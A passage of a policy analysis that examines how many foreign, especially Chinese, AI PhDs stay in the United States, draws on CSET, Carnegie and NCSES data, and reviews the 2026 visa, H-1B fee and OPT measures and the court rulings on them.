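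Mulvey writes that changes in science funding and visa policy have "certainly" influenced the rise among non-citizens. The timing fits, but the survey did not ask graduates why they left. Departures also rose among US citizens, who need no visa, from 5 percent for the class of 2022–23 to 9 percent for the class of 2023–24 and almost 12 percent for the next class. More than half of that increase came in the class of 2023–24, which graduated before the administration took office, so something else was probably already causing more Americans to leave.

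The non-citizen rate has also always varied from year to year. Daniel Gross, who co-wrote the study that traced graduates through their papers, points out that departures were nearly as high at other times in the past 30 years. He wants another year or two of data before drawing a conclusion, Zhang (2026) reports in *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate*. Trevor Owens, AIP's chief research officer, expects the rate to climb further as visa policy develops. The proposed fee on OPT would affect most of those who now stay. *International Students in U.S. Physics and Astronomy Graduate Programs* (Mulvey and Owens, 2025) reports that 82 percent of foreign physics and astronomy PhDs of 2022–24 working in the United States were on OPT.

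## AI researchers and the competition with China

The closest field to AI in the government surveys is computer science, but the match is rough. It includes people who work on databases or computer networks and leaves out those who studied machine learning in a statistics or electrical engineering department. To get figures for AI itself, researchers have had to build their own lists of people and trace where each one went.

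### How many AI PhDs stay

For *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, published in December 2019, four months before its brief on intentions, CSET collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhDs from US universities. About 90 percent of the international graduates took a job in the United States after graduating, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The stay rate was above 90 percent for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75 percent for Europeans. For Chinese graduates it was 91 percent after five years, according to a *Foreign Policy* article that CSET quotes. CSET found no evidence that retention had fallen in the years before the report.

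CSET compares domestic and international graduates, so the 2,000 seem to include Americans, and the rates for smaller countries are probably based on few people. Taiwan's rate looks especially high compared with the 68 percent that NCSES found after five years for all of science and engineering.

Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China. Most went to US allies and partners such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. If fewer than 20 percent leave within five years and fewer than 20 percent of those go to China, then fewer than 4 percent of international AI PhDs move there in that time. CSET put the number of international PhDs in AI-related fields at about 3,000 a year, so at most about 120 from each year's class would move to China.

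Shvadron and colleagues used a language model to sort dissertations into technology areas and found that between 20 and 30 percent of AI-related PhD graduates of all nationalities left the United States within 15 years. The rate for foreign graduates must be higher. If 60 percent of these graduates were foreign, as in computer science today, and nearly all of those who left were foreign, then between a third and a half of the foreign graduates left. This estimate casts some doubt on CSET's expectation that stay rates would remain high after the first five years.

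The estimate covers only graduates who kept publishing, which probably makes departures look more common than they were. Its data end in 2024, so a 15-year rate can only describe people who graduated by 2009, before the deep-learning boom had American companies competing for AI PhDs. The two studies agree on destinations. Among recent STEM graduates who left within five years, about half went to Asia, and 40 percent of those who moved to East or South Asia chose China, which is about a fifth of all who left.

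### One hundred Chinese researchers, six years later

The figures so far give little information about the years after 2018, when relations between the two countries worsened. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed a group of researchers through that period for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They started from a dataset Sheehan had helped build in 2020 for the Paulson Institute. It sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about one submission in five. Exactly 100 of them were doing research at US institutions in 2019 and had earned their first degree in China, which the study uses as a proxy for origin.

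By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, more than half of them at seven large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Another 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

These people had good reasons to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang list long delays in renewing visas, talk in Washington of banning Chinese students, and indictments of Chinese scientists that often collapsed. China had also become a place to do pathbreaking AI research, which it had rarely been five or ten years earlier.

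Because the sample has only 100 people, the true share for similar researchers could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. The sample also excludes the people most likely to have left. Everyone in it was at a US institution in 2019 and had a paper at a top conference, so it misses anyone who went home right after finishing a degree in 2017. It also misses anyone who never published at that level, and employers are probably less willing to sponsor those people for visas. The 87 percent figure is therefore good evidence that established researchers did not leave in large numbers after 2019, but it is not a stay rate for Chinese AI PhDs.

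### Should foreign students go home?

Some US officials think graduates should leave. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a four-year limit on student visas (*Trump Administration Issues Final Rule to End Foreign Student Visa Abuse*, 2026). The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, described students' primary purpose as "completing their studies and returning home" (quoted in Katz, *What an “absurd” new rule on student visas means for international PhDs*, 2026). He mainly objected to people who enrol in one course after another to avoid leaving.

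A different worry, which points to the opposite policy, is that Chinese students learn AI in America and then use it for China. A graduate who goes home takes the training along, while one who stays uses it for an American employer. Chinese officials seem to see it that way too. Zwetsloot writes in *China's Approach to Tech Talent* that they regard America's ability to attract and keep Chinese talent as a serious obstacle to their technological ambitions. For anyone who fears China's gain, training students and then sending them back would be a worse choice than either keeping the graduates or not admitting the students at all.

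The argument for keeping Chinese researchers out is more consistent. CSET answers that most stay, so by excluding them the United States would lose many more researchers than it would deny China. That is convincing on numbers alone, but a stay rate does not measure how much technology leaks. A researcher who lives in California for 30 years could pass on a company's designs, and one who goes home to teach may take nothing unpublished. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* argues for openness but accepts that intellectual property theft and illicit technology transfer are real. It proposes tighter controls in sensitive areas with military uses, instead of restrictions by nationality.

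An average stay rate also does little to settle concerns about losing a few exceptional people. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his PhD in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. He went back to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download and build on. Yang is one of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang identified. Another founded a company, two took senior posts at large Chinese technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. Only three of the 87 who stayed had founded startups, though these numbers are too small to compare as rates.

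The sample has nearly nine people who stayed for each one who went to China. Excluding them would help the United States only if the average returnee did about nine times as much for China as the average stayer does for the United States. The ratio is lower if it includes people who leave soon after graduating. The five-year stay rate for Chinese PhDs in all of science and engineering is 83 percent, which would make the ratio about five to one even if everyone who left went to China.

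Taken alone, Yang might pass that test, but nobody could have picked him out when he applied, and a rule broad enough to exclude him would have excluded most of the others. The comparison also depends on the assumption that students barred from America would learn nothing elsewhere, which was doubtful in 2015 and is false now that China trains so many of its own AI researchers.

The leavers also don't seem to be the strongest graduates in general. Across all STEM fields, Shvadron and colleagues found that graduates who stayed for at least five years published slightly more in that time than those who left, and that the stayers' papers received about 10 percent more patent citations each. This could be because better scientists stay or because working in America makes scientists more productive. The findings don't rule out that a few brilliant scientists leave.

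### The case for easier green cards

People who think the United States gains from these researchers usually want to make staying easier. CSET's 2019 report proposed lifting the numerical caps on green cards for graduates in demand, writing OPT into law and creating a visa for founders. It cited an estimate that an Indian AI PhD sponsored by an employer at that time would wait about 50 years for a green card. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, proposes a special H-1B category for AI researchers. In Axios' *A threat to American AI talent*, Zwetsloot argues that raising the caps would do much more than reallocating an inadequate number of visas.

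It is unclear how many more AI PhDs would stay if green cards came faster. In CSET's data, more than 90 percent of those from China and India already stayed, so this could raise their stay rates in the early years by less than ten percentage points at most. The effect may be larger later, since stay rates for Indian PhDs across all sciences are lower after ten years than after five.

Immigration rules may affect where graduates work more than whether they stay. Among AI PhDs in CSET's data who went into the private sector, more than 40 percent of the Americans worked at small companies, compared with fewer than 20 percent of the international graduates. CSET blames the immigration system, because sponsorship is often too slow and expensive for a startup. International graduates may also prefer large firms for other reasons, such as pay, but those whose right to remain depends on their employer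 have good reason to avoid one that might close within a year.

*High-Skilled Immigration*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, cites a CSET finding that two thirds of the 50 most promising US AI startups on a 2019 *Forbes* list had an immigrant founder. That is a good reason to want immigrants in the country, but these founders started their companies under the existing rules, so the finding does not show how many more companies faster green cards would produce.

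### Whether students still come

The number of foreign researchers the United States keeps is the number it trains multiplied by the share who stay, and a stay rate measures only that share. If the country trains 1,000 Chinese AI PhDs and 90 percent stay, it keeps 900. If it trains only 700, the same stay rate leaves it with 630. The rate could even rise as fewer students come, if those who stop coming are the ones who were least sure about settling in America.

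The Paulson Institute repeated its NeurIPS study in 2022, and Sheehan and Zhuang compare the two conferences.

| Share of sampled authors | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

In 2019, 56 percent of the researchers with a first degree from China were at US institutions and 37 percent were at Chinese ones. The 2022 study does not give the same breakdown, but the table allows an estimate. If almost everyone at a Chinese institution was of Chinese origin, almost 60 percent of the Chinese researchers were working in China by 2022. The assumption seems safe because the same calculation for 2019 gives 38 percent, very close to the actual 37 percent.

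This large shift over three years does not mean that America had fewer Chinese researchers. If the share in third countries did not change, Chinese researchers at US institutions made up about 16 percent of the conference's authors both times. Nearly all the growth was in China. Pandemic travel restrictions also kept some students at home in those years, so part of the shift may have been temporary.

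The Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Victoria Johnston, warns that America's advantages over China in STEM talent are narrowing rapidly. This is consistent with the Carnegie follow-up, because America's lead can shrink without anyone leaving if China trains more people and gives them good jobs.

Recent enrolment figures are worrying for the United States, though less so for PhDs. Childs (2026) reports in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* that the number of new international students at all levels fell by 18 percent in 2025/26. The total number of international graduate students fell by 13 percent. This decline was due to master's students, whose number fell by 22 percent, while the number of doctoral students rose by 3 percent. Graduate enrolment fell by 34 percent among Indian students and by 5 percent among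 Chinese students.

The number of doctoral students has risen, but most of them enrolled in earlier years, so the total would stay high for a while even if far fewer were starting. Preliminary figures for fall 2026 show graduate enrolment falling by another 15 percent, according to Alonso. Katz reports that PhD admissions for the same term, Americans included, were also down 15 percent, partly because of cuts in federal research funding. Most students admitted for that term would not graduate until 2031 or later. The latest official five-year stay rate covers people who graduated in 2017–19, many of whom will have applied to American universities before 2014.

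The rapid fall in international master's students may matter more for AI companies than for research. CSET estimated that US universities produced about 44,000 international master's graduates a year in AI-related fields, almost 15 times the number of PhDs. In *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, Zwetsloot suggested adding master's graduates to the National Science Foundation's surveys of PhD graduates. Without such data, little is known about how many of the country's largest group of foreign AI graduates stay.

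### Visa rules at the end of 2026

The administration has tried to tighten the rules at each stage from study to employment, but the courts have blocked two of its main measures.

International students can still stay for as long as their programme lasts, an arrangement called duration of status. The July 2026 rule would have admitted them for no more than four years, after which they would have needed an extension from the immigration agency. DHS wrote in the rule that it wanted a chance to screen students and was not requiring anyone to finish within four years. But PhD students would routinely have needed extensions. Of 15 former international students who told Katz about their doctorates, only one had finished in four years, and the average was 6.3 years. The American Council on Education's *Federal Court Blocks DHS Rule Ending Duration of Status for International Students* (2026) reports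 that universities also doubted whether the agency could handle so many extension requests on top of its backlog.

The rule never took effect. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV postponed it on 14 September, the day before it was due to start, and struck it down on 16 November. Saylor found that Congress had not given DHS authority "to undermine the F-1 visa program" (quoted in Gibson, *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas*, 2026). Two days after the ruling, it was still unclear whether the government would appeal (The Dispute Index, *DHS duration of status rule vacated*, 2026).

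The H-1B rules are harder to follow because there are two separate charges of about $100,000. President Trump announced the first in September 2025, requiring employers to pay it with each new petition. In *California v. Mullin* (2026), twenty states argued that the payment made it harder to staff public universities, schools and hospitals. A district court threw out the measures implementing it on 8 June 2026, and on 24 July the First Circuit refused to restore them while the government appealed. Trump has since extended the requirement to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the courts were still blocking it at that point. His proclamation directed DHS to apply the payment to workers outside the country,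 so it was never aimed mainly at new graduates already living in the United States.

The second charge would affect those graduates directly. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposal from August, would add a fee of $103,265 to every petition under the annual cap, including those for people with advanced US degrees. Companies, which hire around 60 percent of the AI PhDs in CSET's data, would have to pay the fee, but universities would not because they are exempt from the cap. A large AI company might well pay that much for a researcher, but many startups could not afford to, so the fee would probably push even more international graduates towards big firms and universities.

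Graduates can still work under OPT for now, but the administration has proposed charging colleges at least $70,000 for each student who applies. Of the universities that answered the fall 2026 enrolment survey, 95 percent said that prospective students would look elsewhere if the government limited OPT. The universities are guessing, and they have an interest in the outcome. But someone who starts a PhD in 2027 will need OPT in about 2032, and has to choose a country now without knowing whether OPT will still exist.
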